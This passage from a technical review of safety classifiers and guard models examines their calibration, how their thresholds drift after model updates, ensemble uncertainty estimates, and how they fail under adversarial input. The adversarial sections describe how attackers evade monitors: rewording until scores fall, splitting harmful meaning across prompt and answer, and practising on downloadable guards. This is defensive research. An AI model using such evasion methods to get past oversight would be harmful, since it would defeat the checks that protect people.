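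### Datasets that the classifier has never seen

Benchmarks usually hide these problems because their test examples come from the same sources as the training examples. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) instead leaves one whole dataset out of training at a time. It uses about 105,000 texts from 18 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, ordinary prompts and *prompt injections* (malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads). A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in the usual test, where every dataset contributes to training, and 0.912 when each dataset in turn was left out. For three other models, AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

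Part of this fall may come from scores shifting between datasets rather than from worse ranking within them. The AUROC of 0.912 was calculated by pooling the predictions from all the datasets, so a dataset whose scores all run high lowers it even if the examples within that dataset are ranked correctly. Within the six datasets that contain both classes, the AUROC ranged from 0.994 down to 0.655. The lowest figure was for BIPIA, a collection of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, so the ranking within that dataset was poor.

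The threshold that gave the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. Using 0.50 everywhere lowered F1 by 17 points on BIPIA and by 8 on another set of prompt injections, but by less than one point on two others. The range overstates how far the scores moved, because the best F1 threshold also depends on the share of texts that are malicious. About 95% of the BIPIA texts are malicious, so flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.98, and a very low threshold would give a high F1 with almost any classifier. But a threshold of 0.01 was also best for a dataset in which only 37% of texts are malicious.

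The harmless datasets are clearer evidence, since prevalence can't affect an FPR. With a threshold of 0.50, a probe trained on every dataset except Dolly wrongly flagged 0.4% of Dolly prompts. With the same threshold, a probe trained on every dataset except business emails from Enron wrongly flagged 17.4% of those emails, an FPR more than 40 times as high.

*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) reports a similar test of scores that estimate whether a guard's decision is correct, rather than whether a text is harmful. Separate models learned to produce these scores for three guards on 12 datasets and were then applied to a thirteenth. Some of the models produced probabilities, which could still help to separate right decisions from wrong ones on the new dataset even when their calibration got worse.

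Faulkner and colleagues tested how useful the order of the scores was by keeping only the highest-scoring decisions, measuring the error rate among them, and averaging that rate over every possible number of decisions kept. The best rankings reduced this average from 33–44% to 17–22%. At the best cut-offs, a user could keep 37.5% to 52.0% of a guard's decisions with an error rate of 15%. The results varied sharply between guards and datasets. A user with no labels from the new dataset would also have to guess which cut-off gives a 15% error rate, because the order of the scores doesn't show it.

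### When the developer updates the watched model

An activation probe's threshold can stop working even if users send the same prompts, because updating the model changes the activations the probe reads. Shire and Kim trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the monitored model with a later version without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 updates of public models and repeated two of the tests on a second dataset, for a total of 18 tests.

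The FPR at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. The table shows six of the tests, with the ratio of the new FPR to the old averaged over many random divisions of the harmless prompts.

| Update | FPR multiplied by | Recall before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base model to chat model | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
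| Gemma 2 9B, base model to chat model | 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base model to fine-tuned model | 5.9 | 71.0%, 89.8% | 0.973, 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base models | 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2 7B to Qwen2.5 7B, chat models | 1.03 | 74.3%, 69.7% | 0.979, 0.975 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 to v0.2, chat models | 0.055 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the first row, the average FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by only 0.006. In the last row, the probe became much more permissive and its recall fell by half, again with almost no change in AUROC. A developer who checked only the ranking would miss both changes. Shire and Kim applied another benchmark's rule, which counts a probe as outdated if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or is below 0.70. Neither condition was met in any of the 18 tests.

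Most of the change came from a simple movement of the scores. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the same values afterwards. Shire and Kim replaced each old score x, which here is a logit and can be any number, with

μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁ / σ₀

and calculated the FPR at the old threshold. For 57 of 63 combinations of update and layer, this gave the change in FPR to within a factor of 1.5. In the 22 where the rate had changed substantially, it succeeded in 17. The formula is strictly increasing, so it leaves the order of the harmless prompts alone. It also has the same form as Platt scaling, so for a movement like this, two new constants would be enough to restore the scores. The formula needs the mean and standard deviation after the update, so it explains the change but can't predict it.

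These results don't show how often updates cause trouble in practice. Eight of the nine tests in the first group failed, but almost all the tests in that group replaced a base model with a chat model, which a company that already runs a chatbot would rarely do. The second group mostly started from chat models, and three of its nine tests failed. In two of those three, the input format also changed. Later steps in training the same chat model made little difference. All the models were small, with at most nine billion parameters.

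Fine-tuning for safety may shift the FPR more than other fine-tuning does. In a separate experiment, Shire and Kim trained Mistral 7B for 25 steps on either general instructions or examples of safe answers. In the worst layer, the FPR was 1.6 times its target after the general training and 21 times its target after the safety training. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards what the probe treats as harmful. Each figure comes from a single training run.

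### What a flag rate can and can't reveal

The cheapest warning sign is the share of all outputs that the filter flags:

flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × FPR

In the four-bin example, a threshold of 0.30 flags 1% of outputs. If that share rises to 2%, prevalence may have increased from 1% to 2.25%, or the FPR may have increased from 0.2% to 1.2%. Labelling a few dozen flagged outputs would show which, because about 90% of flags would be correct if prevalence had risen and about 40% if the FPR had.

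A fall in the flag rate is harder to interpret, because the rate falls to 0.6% whether recall or prevalence halves. The share of correct flags is also the same in both cases, so labelling flagged outputs doesn't show which one happened. The developer has to look at outputs that passed. A random 1,000 of them would include about six harmful ones if recall had halved and about one if prevalence had halved.

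After a model update, the developer can run stored harmless prompts through the new model and count how many score at or above the old threshold. Shire and Kim compared this check with others on probes at many layers. They counted a probe as damaged if its false positive rate had at least doubled or fallen by at least half.

| Check | Damaged probes detected | Undamaged probes cleared |
|---|---|---|
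| Fall in AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |
| Count of stored harmless prompts flagged | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| FPR estimated from the mean and standard deviation | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| General test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The simple count works about as well as the estimate that assumes scores follow a bell curve. The general test raises many needless alarms because scores can change without any prompts crossing the threshold.

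### Resetting the threshold and what it needs

In the nine tests where Shire and Kim reset the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts, the average FPR returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The developer needs no new labels, but must have kept the prompts themselves, not just their old scores, and must have access to the new model's activations. Resetting the threshold does not necessarily restore recall. After the largest change in the table, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 39.6% before the update.

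A developer can use stored prompts to correct the threshold for a new model, but not for new users. If the traffic has also changed, the developer needs recent prompts that someone has confirmed are harmless. Some services can't make that check. Faulkner and colleagues describe privacy rules that prevent staff from reading users' inputs, and stricter rules that also keep the text from other models.

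Keeping the flag rate constant, so that the filter always flags the top 1% of traffic, requires no labels, but it works only while prevalence stays the same. If harmful outputs become more common, the filter misses a larger share of them. When prevalence in the four-bin example rises from 1% to 5%, the top 1% has room for only a fifth of the harmful outputs, and recall falls from 80.2% to about 20%. Shire and Kim found the same effect with real scores. When the harmful share of traffic rose from 1% to 5% during an update, a threshold based on its old rank in the traffic gave recall between 20.5% and 22.9% on one of their two datasets.

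A developer can restore a threshold's FPR with harmless examples alone, and the conformal guarantee applies again if these are exchangeable with current harmless traffic. Restoring calibrated probabilities by refitting Platt scaling also requires labelled harmful outputs, which are much scarcer, and an estimate of current prevalence. After a model update, the developer can run old harmful prompts through the new model to measure recall on them, but this doesn't measure recall on kinds of harm that have appeared since.

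## Whether ensembles tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart

When traffic changes, a developer needs new labels to reset a classifier's threshold or recalibrate its probabilities. An ensemble might give a warning before those labels exist, because the system can hold back an unfamiliar output if the ensemble's members disagree about it.

An ensemble can tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart only if disagreement between its members measures epistemic uncertainty and their average entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty. Disagreement should then be highest on unfamiliar inputs that the ensemble gets wrong, and it should shrink as the training set grows. Average entropy should be high for texts that divide human raters. In tests by Heiss and colleagues, the epistemic estimate fell with ten times as much training data. Evidence on the other two predictions is weaker.

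### Ensembles of reward models

In an early test on language models, Gleave and Irving (*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, 2022) trained ensembles of reward models to predict which of two summaries a person would prefer. They started every member from the same pre-trained language model, gave each its own randomly initialized final layer, and fine-tuned the whole network. For each member, every training comparison had an equal chance of counting double or being left out.

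The ensemble's probabilities were well calibrated, but the disagreement between its members was of little use. Gleave and Irving first used it to choose which comparisons to label, picking the one from every 16 random candidates on which the members' predictions varied most. After 4,096 labels, the resulting model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

The rule for choosing comparisons could have been at fault, so they also tested the uncertainty estimate directly. They trained one model on all the human comparisons and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn at random from those probabilities, so they knew the aleatoric uncertainty of every comparison exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and the ensemble's actual error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, so even with 42 members, disagreement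 explained only about 13% of the variation.

If q is the true probability and p̄ is the mean of the members' scores p_m, then

average of (p_m − q)² = variance of the scores + (p̄ − q)²

Disagreement among the members measures only the variance, so it misses any mistake that they all share. Suppose five members score an output 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14, and the true probability is 0.80. The variance is 0.0002, while the squared error of the mean is 0.46. Gleave and Irving suspect that their members were too similar because they all came from one pre-trained model, but they did not test this by training an ensemble from several pre-trained models.

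Disagreement between ensemble members can still be useful when they share a starting point. Duan and colleagues halved their labelling with an ensemble of heads on one network. But their task was mathematics, and people disagree more about summaries. Reward models of the size that Gleave and Irving mainly used for summaries matched the human choice only about 62% of the time. Many moderation decisions are probably more like judging summaries than mathematics.

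*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four newer ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, two of which use ensembles. The base models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. No method was consistently best, and results depended most on the choice and size of the base model. Methods that leave the base model unchanged did much better when its developers had already trained it on human preferences.

Each method gives an upper and a lower bound on the probability that people prefer one answer to another. For the two base models that *RewardUQ* examines most closely, the calibration error of these bounds was below one percentage point. However, this error counts only bounds that exclude the observed frequency, so bounds of 0 and 1 for every pair would have no error. A separate ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. Neither measure shows whether a method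 separates missing knowledge from disagreement among people.

Like guard models, reward models are usually fine-tuned language models that score text. But a reward model learns which of two answers people prefer, while a guard estimates whether a single text breaks a rule. Few studies have directly tested whether ensembles of guards can tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart. Hu compared four guards and six general-purpose models but did not train ensembles of them.

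Hu sampled five answers per text and measured how often they agreed. Agreement predicted errors less well than the probabilities of the two labels did. A model that gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.7 will choose it in about 70% of samples, so five samples give only a rough estimate of a number that the developer can read directly. Samples from one model also can't show what a differently trained model would answer.

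### Two estimates that rise and fall together

If the two estimates measured different things, they should often rank images differently. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested this on image classifiers by applying the entropy formula to 12 methods that produce several predictions per image, including ensembles. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the rank correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99. On CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset, it was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12 methods.

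Some correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet, so the classifiers had fewer of them to learn from. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

Part of the rest probably comes from the formula itself. If two members' logits are −0.5 and 0.5, the aleatoric part is 0.96 bits and the epistemic part is 0.044 bits. If the logits are −4.5 and −3.5, the two parts fall to 0.14 and 0.003 bits. The logits are 1 apart in both cases, but both estimates are much lower when the scores are close to zero, as most of a guard's scores should be.

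Using two unrelated methods worked better. Mucsányi and colleagues measured aleatoric uncertainty with the entropy of a single ordinary network's predictions, and epistemic uncertainty with the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far an image's activations lie from the averages for the known categories. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.15. The distance was the best of all the methods at distinguishing corrupted images from clean ones, and it was unrelated to disagreement among human labellers.

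But the researchers had tuned the distance on the same kinds and strength of corruption they tested it on, and its advantage disappeared when they made the corruption one level stronger. Nobody can tune a detector in advance on every new kind of harmful text. All the data were images, so the correlations may be stronger or weaker for guards.

### What human raters disagree about

Checking an aleatoric estimate requires knowing how much people disagree, and a few raters can't show this. Suppose 30% of people would call a text unsafe. Three randomly chosen raters would all agree 37% of the time, which would make the text look clear-cut. At least two of the three would call it unsafe 22% of the time.

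*DICES Dataset* (2023) presents over 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations. In one part, 123 people rated each of 350 conversations in which users had tried to provoke unsafe answers. *DICES Dataset* flags 19 of these raters as unreliable, and *GRASP* (2023), a method for studying disagreement between groups of raters, excludes them. The remaining 104 ratings per conversation are enough to estimate a 30% share of unsafe ratings to within about 9 percentage points.

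Even with this many raters, DICES found many disagreements, which it attributes to the subjectivity of the task. A single "safe" or "unsafe" label hides this disagreement. Some of it is not irreducible, though, because a clearer policy can settle some cases.

Ensembles have no clear advantage at predicting disagreement among labellers. In the image tests by Mucsányi and colleagues, almost every method's uncertainty, including the plain single network's, had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with that disagreement.

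A classifier can instead learn to predict annotators' disagreement from examples. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, CREDENCE. It scores a text on attributes that people can understand, such as whether a review praises the service, then combines the scores into a label. Five heads score each attribute, and the variance of their scores is the epistemic estimate. A separate output, trained on how much human annotators disagreed, gives the aleatoric estimate.

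The table shows rank correlations for toxic posts and restaurant reviews. "Errors" is the correlation between the epistemic estimate and wrong predictions, and "raters" is the correlation between the aleatoric estimate and disagreement among annotators.

| Method | Toxic posts, errors | Toxic posts, raters | Reviews, errors | Reviews, raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separately trained models | 0.195 | 0.267 | 0.201 | 0.345 |
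| Ensemble that scores attributes first | 0.184 | 0.271 | 0.189 | 0.356 |
| CREDENCE, best version | 0.289 | 0.463 | 0.302 | 0.785 |

The correlations with errors make the relationship look weaker than it is, because a prediction can only be right or wrong. For the toxic posts, a correlation of 0.289 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.70 for picking out wrong predictions, and 0.195 to about 0.63. CREDENCE's best version uses a stronger language model than some of the others, which may account for part of its lead.

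The gain in predicting rater disagreement came from the separate output. When Mukherjee and colleagues removed it from a version for the restaurant reviews, the correlation with rater disagreement fell from 0.785 to 0.356, the same as for an ordinary ensemble. The correlation between the heads' variance and errors barely changed. A developer who wants to find contested texts therefore needs labels from several raters per text, but not necessarily an ensemble. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) similarly trains a toxicity classifier to predict annotator disagreement as a second task.

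### Objections to the split itself

Some researchers doubt that better ensembles would solve the problem. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue that average entropy and mutual information are incoherent as measures of the two kinds of uncertainty. They also question whether total uncertainty is the sum of the two.

An extreme case shows why one might doubt the formula. If an ensemble has many members and their scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the scores give no indication of the true probability. The formula nevertheless counts 0.28 bits of the uncertainty as epistemic and 0.72 bits as aleatoric. It therefore attributes most of the uncertainty to ambiguity in the text, although the scores provide no evidence of ambiguity and a reader might find the text perfectly clear.

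In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) object that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for many different quantities, including noise in the training data, noise in the test data, and the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited training. The members' average entropy is only an estimate of this last quantity, and it can be very inaccurate when data are limited. In some published experiments, assuming that more data would remove all the uncertainty would have been more accurate than using this estimate.

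They propose starting from the decision. Uncertainty is then the expected loss from the best available action, and the reducible part is how much that loss would fall after a particular step, such as collecting 1,000 more labels. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a guard's uncertainty at a calibrated score p is

expected loss = min(1 − p, 20p)

The expected loss that review prevents is highest, at 0.95, for outputs that score at the flagging threshold of 4.8%, and falls to 0.5 for outputs that score 50%. Ranking by entropy would put the outputs that score 50% first. A developer who wants reviewers to prevent as much loss as possible should therefore send them outputs that score near 4.8%.

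Bickford Smith and colleagues still found that mutual information did better than total entropy for choosing training examples. They suggest this is because it roughly tracks how much the model would learn from the next label, even when it poorly estimates how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove. A measure can therefore help with one decision without correctly separating the two kinds of uncertainty.

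Defenders of the distinction reply that ignoring epistemic uncertainty is also a mistake. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) points out that the classical rule for when a classifier should decline to answer assumes the true probabilities are known, so it accounts only for aleatoric uncertainty. Under this rule, a classifier would accept a confident score on an unfamiliar text even if the training data gave that score little support.

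Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (*Unified Uncertainty Calibration*, 2023) attribute the problem to how systems usually combine the two uncertainty estimates. A common rule declines to classify any input whose epistemic uncertainty is above a threshold and ignores that uncertainty for the rest. This rule can reject an unusual input that is easy to classify. They instead add an "unknown" class and fit a function that turns epistemic uncertainty into that class's logit. A guard built this way could give an ambiguous text probabilities of 0.4 for safe, 0.6 for unsafe and 0 for unknown, while an unfamiliar text might get 0.9 for unknown.

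The method did better than the common rule on a range of image benchmarks. But it has no real examples of unknown inputs to learn from, so Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz take the 5% of familiar examples with the highest epistemic uncertainty and label them "unknown".

### Whether the split changes what a developer should do

Telling the two kinds of uncertainty apart matters for only some of the ways a developer can respond to uncertainty. A reviewer with the authority to interpret the policy can settle both ambiguous and unfamiliar texts. If the scores are calibrated, the developer can judge the value of such a review from the expected loss, whatever the cause of the uncertainty. The distinction could still help the developer decide what to label or when to run a stronger classifier.

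*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) distinguishes the two kinds of uncertainty in toxicity classifiers but combines them in a single score for deciding which comments moderators should see.

In the image tests, a single network's score was also hard to beat at finding likely mistakes. Mucsányi and colleagues compared 18 methods on ImageNet, and most were within 0.014 of the plain network's AUROC at predicting which answers were wrong. Only a few beat the plain network at leaving out the most uncertain images and classifying the rest accurately.

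Disagreement may help more when inputs change. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) compared seven classifiers that detect glaucoma in eye images and refer doubtful cases to a doctor. Two learned during training when to refer a case, and the other five referred a case whenever an uncertainty estimate was high. About 3% of the 101,442 images showed glaucoma.

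Both trained methods started to refer the wrong cases as the share of referrals rose. One method's inputs included an ensemble's uncertainty estimates, but it learned to refer mostly images of diseased eyes, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. On ordinary images, simply referring cases with scores close to 0.5 worked as intended.

When Wundram and Baumgartner added noise to the images, only two methods continued to work as intended. Both sample several versions of one network's weights and measure how much the predictions vary. Another method, which randomly switches off parts of the network and measures the resulting variation, performed badly even on ordinary images. Variation between predictions can therefore be useful on unfamiliar inputs, depending on how a developer produces it. On real images from a different camera, every classifier was so inaccurate that the researchers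 could not meaningfully test referral.

Mukherjee and colleagues assign an action to each combination of the two estimates. The table shows how often CREDENCE's predictions on restaurant reviews were right, with each estimate split at its median.

| Disagreement between heads | Estimated ambiguity | Proposed action | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Accept the prediction | 78.8% |
| High | Low | Collect training data | 56.6% |
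| Low | High | Send to a person | 85.7% |
| High | High | Decline to decide | 65.3% |

The predictions sent to a person were right more often than the ones accepted automatically, so a platform trying to catch mistakes would be reviewing the wrong group. Sending these predictions to a person makes sense only if the reviewer's job is to rule on contested cases, which Yadav also found to be a different task from preventing serious errors.

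When disagreement between heads was high, accuracy was 20 to 22 percentage points lower at both levels of ambiguity. But Mukherjee and colleagues did not check how much of this difference could have been predicted from the average score alone. A fair test would compare the total loss of two rules given the same number of reviews and the same new training labels. One rule would use only a recalibrated average score, and the other would also use the split between the two kinds of uncertainty.

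Without such a test on guards, developers have little reason to train an ensemble just to separate the two kinds of uncertainty when deciding whether to flag an output, pass it or send a likely mistake to a reviewer. A recalibrated average score is enough for those decisions. Disagreement among the ensemble's members has sometimes helped in choosing what to label and in detecting unfamiliar inputs, so it is worth testing as an additional signal for both. To find texts that divide people, a developer should collect several ratings per text and train a classifier to predict disagreement among the raters.

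## What adversarial inputs do to calibration, ranking and ensembles

Calibration and AUROC are averages over a set of outputs, but attackers look for the outputs a classifier gets wrong. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon rewords the request until the classifier gives a harmful answer a low score. A classifier that rarely errs on ordinary traffic can do very badly on answers found this way.

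### An attacker selects the mistakes

In the four-bin example, 48 of the 96,000 outputs with the lowest score are harmful. Suppose attackers learn how to produce more harmful outputs with that score, while all other traffic stays the same. The "corrected" scores in the table are the harm rates an engineer observed before the attacks.

| Attacks added | Share harmful at score 0.10 | Recall at threshold 0.30 | AUROC | ECE, raw scores | ECE, corrected scores |
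|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05% | 80.2% | 0.972 | 10.4% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 40.1% | 0.728 | 9.4% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 7.3% | 0.529 | 1.3% | 9.1% |

With 10,000 attacks, the order of the two lowest bins reverses, and outputs scored 0.10 are harmful more often than outputs scored 0.20, of which 5% are harmful. Yet the ECE of the raw scores drops to 1.3%, because 0.10 used to be far above the rate of harmful outputs in the lowest bin and is now close to it. A developer who tracked only ECE would think the classifier had improved while it was missing 93% of harmful outputs.

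The corrected scores become less accurate. The engineer could refit them to the new traffic, which would make the probabilities accurate again for as long as the attackers kept up the same volume. Refitting wouldn't help the filter, because the attacks have the same score as 95,952 harmless outputs and no threshold can separate them.

This selection occurred with Redwood's injury classifier. Ziegler and colleagues report that contractors could submit a deceptive example only if the classifier scored it below 0.05 and they believed it described an injury. If the scores had been calibrated for such texts, at most 5% would have described an injury. Other labellers judged that 46% of the training examples written by hand described an injury, as did 62% of those written with a software tool.

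### Repeated attempts and lapsed guarantees

A conformal limit on missed harms assumes that new harmful outputs are exchangeable with those in the developer's sample, so it no longer holds when an attacker chooses the next one. Suppose a threshold misses 1% of harmful outputs like those in the sample. If an attacker sends independent requests of that kind, the chance that at least one gets through is 63% after 100 requests and 95% after 300. The 1% limit still applies to a request picked at random from the series, but the attacker needs only one to succeed. An attacker who learns from each refusal will usually need fewer attempts than one who sends independent requests.

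The limit on false alarms can still hold during an attack, because it depends on harmless outputs and attackers don't change what ordinary users write. But it holds only if the developer doesn't change the threshold, and catching the attacks in the four-bin example would mean flagging every output.

Failed attempts also leave evidence. An attacker with a 1% chance of success per request triggers 99 flags on average before the first success, and a developer who reviews accounts with repeated flags may step in sooner. Such reviews work less well when anyone can download the guard, since attackers can practise on their own copy.

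Results on a fixed collection of attacks are weak evidence of how a detector will perform against an attacker who can adapt. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that detectors which look convincing against fixed attacks often fail once the attacker knows the detector.

### Guard models on jailbreak prompts

Liu and colleagues tested guards on about 600 prompts from various jailbreak methods and on language models' answers to them. They also tested the guards on plain harmful requests from the same benchmark, HarmBench, and on nearly all the same answers, each paired with the plain version of its request. The table gives the ECE for the six guards that can classify both prompts and answers.

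| Guard | Plain harmful prompts | Jailbreak prompts | Answers with plain prompt | Answers with jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 68.1% | 69.3% | 23.2% | 30.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 30.3% | 59.6% | 24.9% | 24.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.8% | 46.2% | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| Aegis Guard Defensive | 50.5% | 40.4% | 26.1% | 21.5% |
| Aegis Guard Permissive | 59.4% | 54.4% | 18.0% | 12.1% |
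| WildGuard | 6.3% | 34.9% | 12.8% | 13.1% |

When the guards classified prompts, the jailbreak wording greatly increased the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. The other three guards already had ECEs above 50% on plain requests. When they classified answers, the attack made little difference to the average ECE across the six guards, which was 22.0% with the plain prompt and 20.5% with the jailbreak prompt. Liu and colleagues suggest that jailbreak prompts differ more from ordinary prompts than the resulting answers differ from ordinary answers. Prompt length doesn't explain the errors, since the three Llama Guards had high ECEs on short, medium and long jailbreak prompts.

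WildGuard's result looks paradoxical, because Liu and colleagues also report an F1 score of 92.8% for it on the jailbreak prompts. Because their ECE uses confidence in the label, which can't exceed 100%, over-confidence can add no more to it than the share of wrong labels. If TP is the number of harmful prompts flagged and E is the number of errors of both kinds, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + E)

An F1 of 92.8% means there are about 0.155 wrong labels for every true positive. Wrong labels and true positives together can't exceed the number of prompts, so at most 13.4% of the labels are wrong. At least 21 points of the 34.9% would then have to come from under-confidence, where labels were right more often than the guard's confidence implied.

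That inference holds only if both figures were computed from the same labels, and another of the paper's results suggests they weren't. Contextual calibration multiplies WildGuard's odds of harm by 199, because WildGuard rates a blank prompt 99.5% safe. If all the jailbreak prompts are harmful, an F1 of 92.8% means WildGuard scored 86.6% of them at 0.5 or more, and the correction would raise all of those scores to at least 0.995. Only the 13.4% it missed could still have a large gap between score and label, so the ECE should fall to 14% or less, but Liu and colleagues report 26.2%. The figures could be consistent if at least 14% of the prompts were harmless, which would be odd for a collection of jailbreaks.

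On two sets of plain harmful prompts, the same correction reduced WildGuard's ECE to 0.1% and 0.2%. So the more likely explanation for the remaining 26.2% is that WildGuard rated many jailbreak prompts safe with high confidence, consistent with the selection argument. The paper's reliability diagrams cover other datasets, so they can't confirm this or rule it out.

Liu and colleagues report no AUROC or recall at a fixed false-positive rate for these prompts. In a comparison with earlier work, Hu also lists their study as measuring calibration but not how well confidence ranks errors. The jailbreak prompts may or may not still have scored above most harmless prompts. If they did, a lower threshold would catch them.

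Calibration on answers also varied with the model that wrote them. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on answers from Qwen and 37.3% on answers from Koala, and Llama Guard's ranged from 10.5% to 49.4% across ten models. Each model supplied only 33 to 69 answers, so chance accounts for part of the spread. All nine guards had an ECE of zero on GPT-4's answers. The attacks had failed against GPT-4, and its plain refusals were easy to label.

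### Whether the order survives

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measures ranking for the automatic judges that researchers use to decide whether an attack has worked. Many of these judges are guard models. Schwinn and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to four open models, either plainly or with one of four attack methods. A first judge flagged answers as harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of the flagged answers and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful.

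Schwinn and colleagues then ran four other judges, including Llama Guard 3, on the labelled answers. For answers from Llama 3.1 8B, one of them, JailJudge, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. A ranking that close to guessing isn't useful at any threshold. However, the labelled set leaves out everything the first judge rated safe, including most plain refusals. Other judges would probably rank those refusals correctly, so the AUROC over all answers would be higher.

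The low share of harmful answers shows that searching for high scores turns up a classifier's errors, just as searching for low scores does. One of the attack methods can draw up to 10,000 answers to a request and keep the one the judge rates most harmful. With that many draws, it often finds a harmless answer that the judge overrates. In one comparison, this method appeared to be the most successful attack, but it came last once Schwinn and colleagues corrected for the judge's false positives.

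An average over many kinds of attack can hide a complete failure on one. If a detector catches 95% of attacks from eleven families and none from a twelfth, its average recall is 87%, but an attacker who uses the twelfth always evades it. Tehabsim and colleagues found similar gaps when they tested detectors on twelve families of jailbreaks. After they reset the thresholds on real users' prompts, some detectors had high AUROC but low recall on the same family.

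Another experiment changed the stored examples that the detector MTK compares prompts with. Each version replaced some of the harmful examples with ones that resembled a single attack, kept the total the same, and reset the threshold. Better coverage of one attack family could reduce coverage of others, so a developer who patches a detector after each new attack has to retest it on the old ones. These results count attack prompts detected, not harmful answers prevented, because a manual audit had shown that the available harm labels were unreliable.

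### Redwood's adversarial training

Redwood retrained its injury classifier on texts written to fool it, a method called *adversarial training*, and measured how long contractors then took to find a new failure. The table gives average times with 95% confidence intervals.

| Contractors worked | Classifier trained on stories only | After all the adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the software tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |
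| With the software tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

The extra training doubled the effort required to find a failure, and the remaining failures tended to be less blatant. Average recall on the ordinary test did not reflect this improvement, because the classifiers with and without the extra training missed the same number of injurious snippets.

The contractors could still break the classifier in under an hour. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022), Ziegler, who posts as dmz, concludes that the classifier was not adversarially robust and that Redwood's first announcement had been too positive. After the paper came out, a colleague used the tool to write a sentence describing a gruesome death in about 40 minutes. The classifier gave the sentence a 0.10% chance of being injurious, below even the very strict thresholds Redwood had chosen.

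The classifier also scored more than 99% of the tool-assisted validation examples below 50%, even though labellers had judged about two thirds of them injurious. These scores were badly wrong as probabilities, but a filter with a threshold near 0.2% could still have caught many of the examples. The longer search times suggest that the training did push some scores above that threshold.

The improvement may not extend far to other attacks. dmz suspects that much of it came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' examples. Many contractors had found simple tactics and reused them, and the team updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final tool. Retraining more often might have forced the contractors to find new tactics. Most of their examples were also borderline, because the team had asked for text that scored as low as possible while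 still counting as injurious. The classifier was therefore trained on few blatant injuries that had been disguised.

### Attempts to break Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic tested four generations of its weapons filters by paying outsiders to attack them, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to at least six of eight target questions and each of those answers scores at least half as high for detail as an unguarded model's answer.

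| System | Guarded model | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Production system with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

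The rate fell by almost three quarters from the first system to the last. The first system's structure let attackers evade it with a prompt and an answer that each looked harmless alone. A classifier that processes both together can detect their combined meaning. Such evasion also leaves the attacker with a less accurate model. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other.

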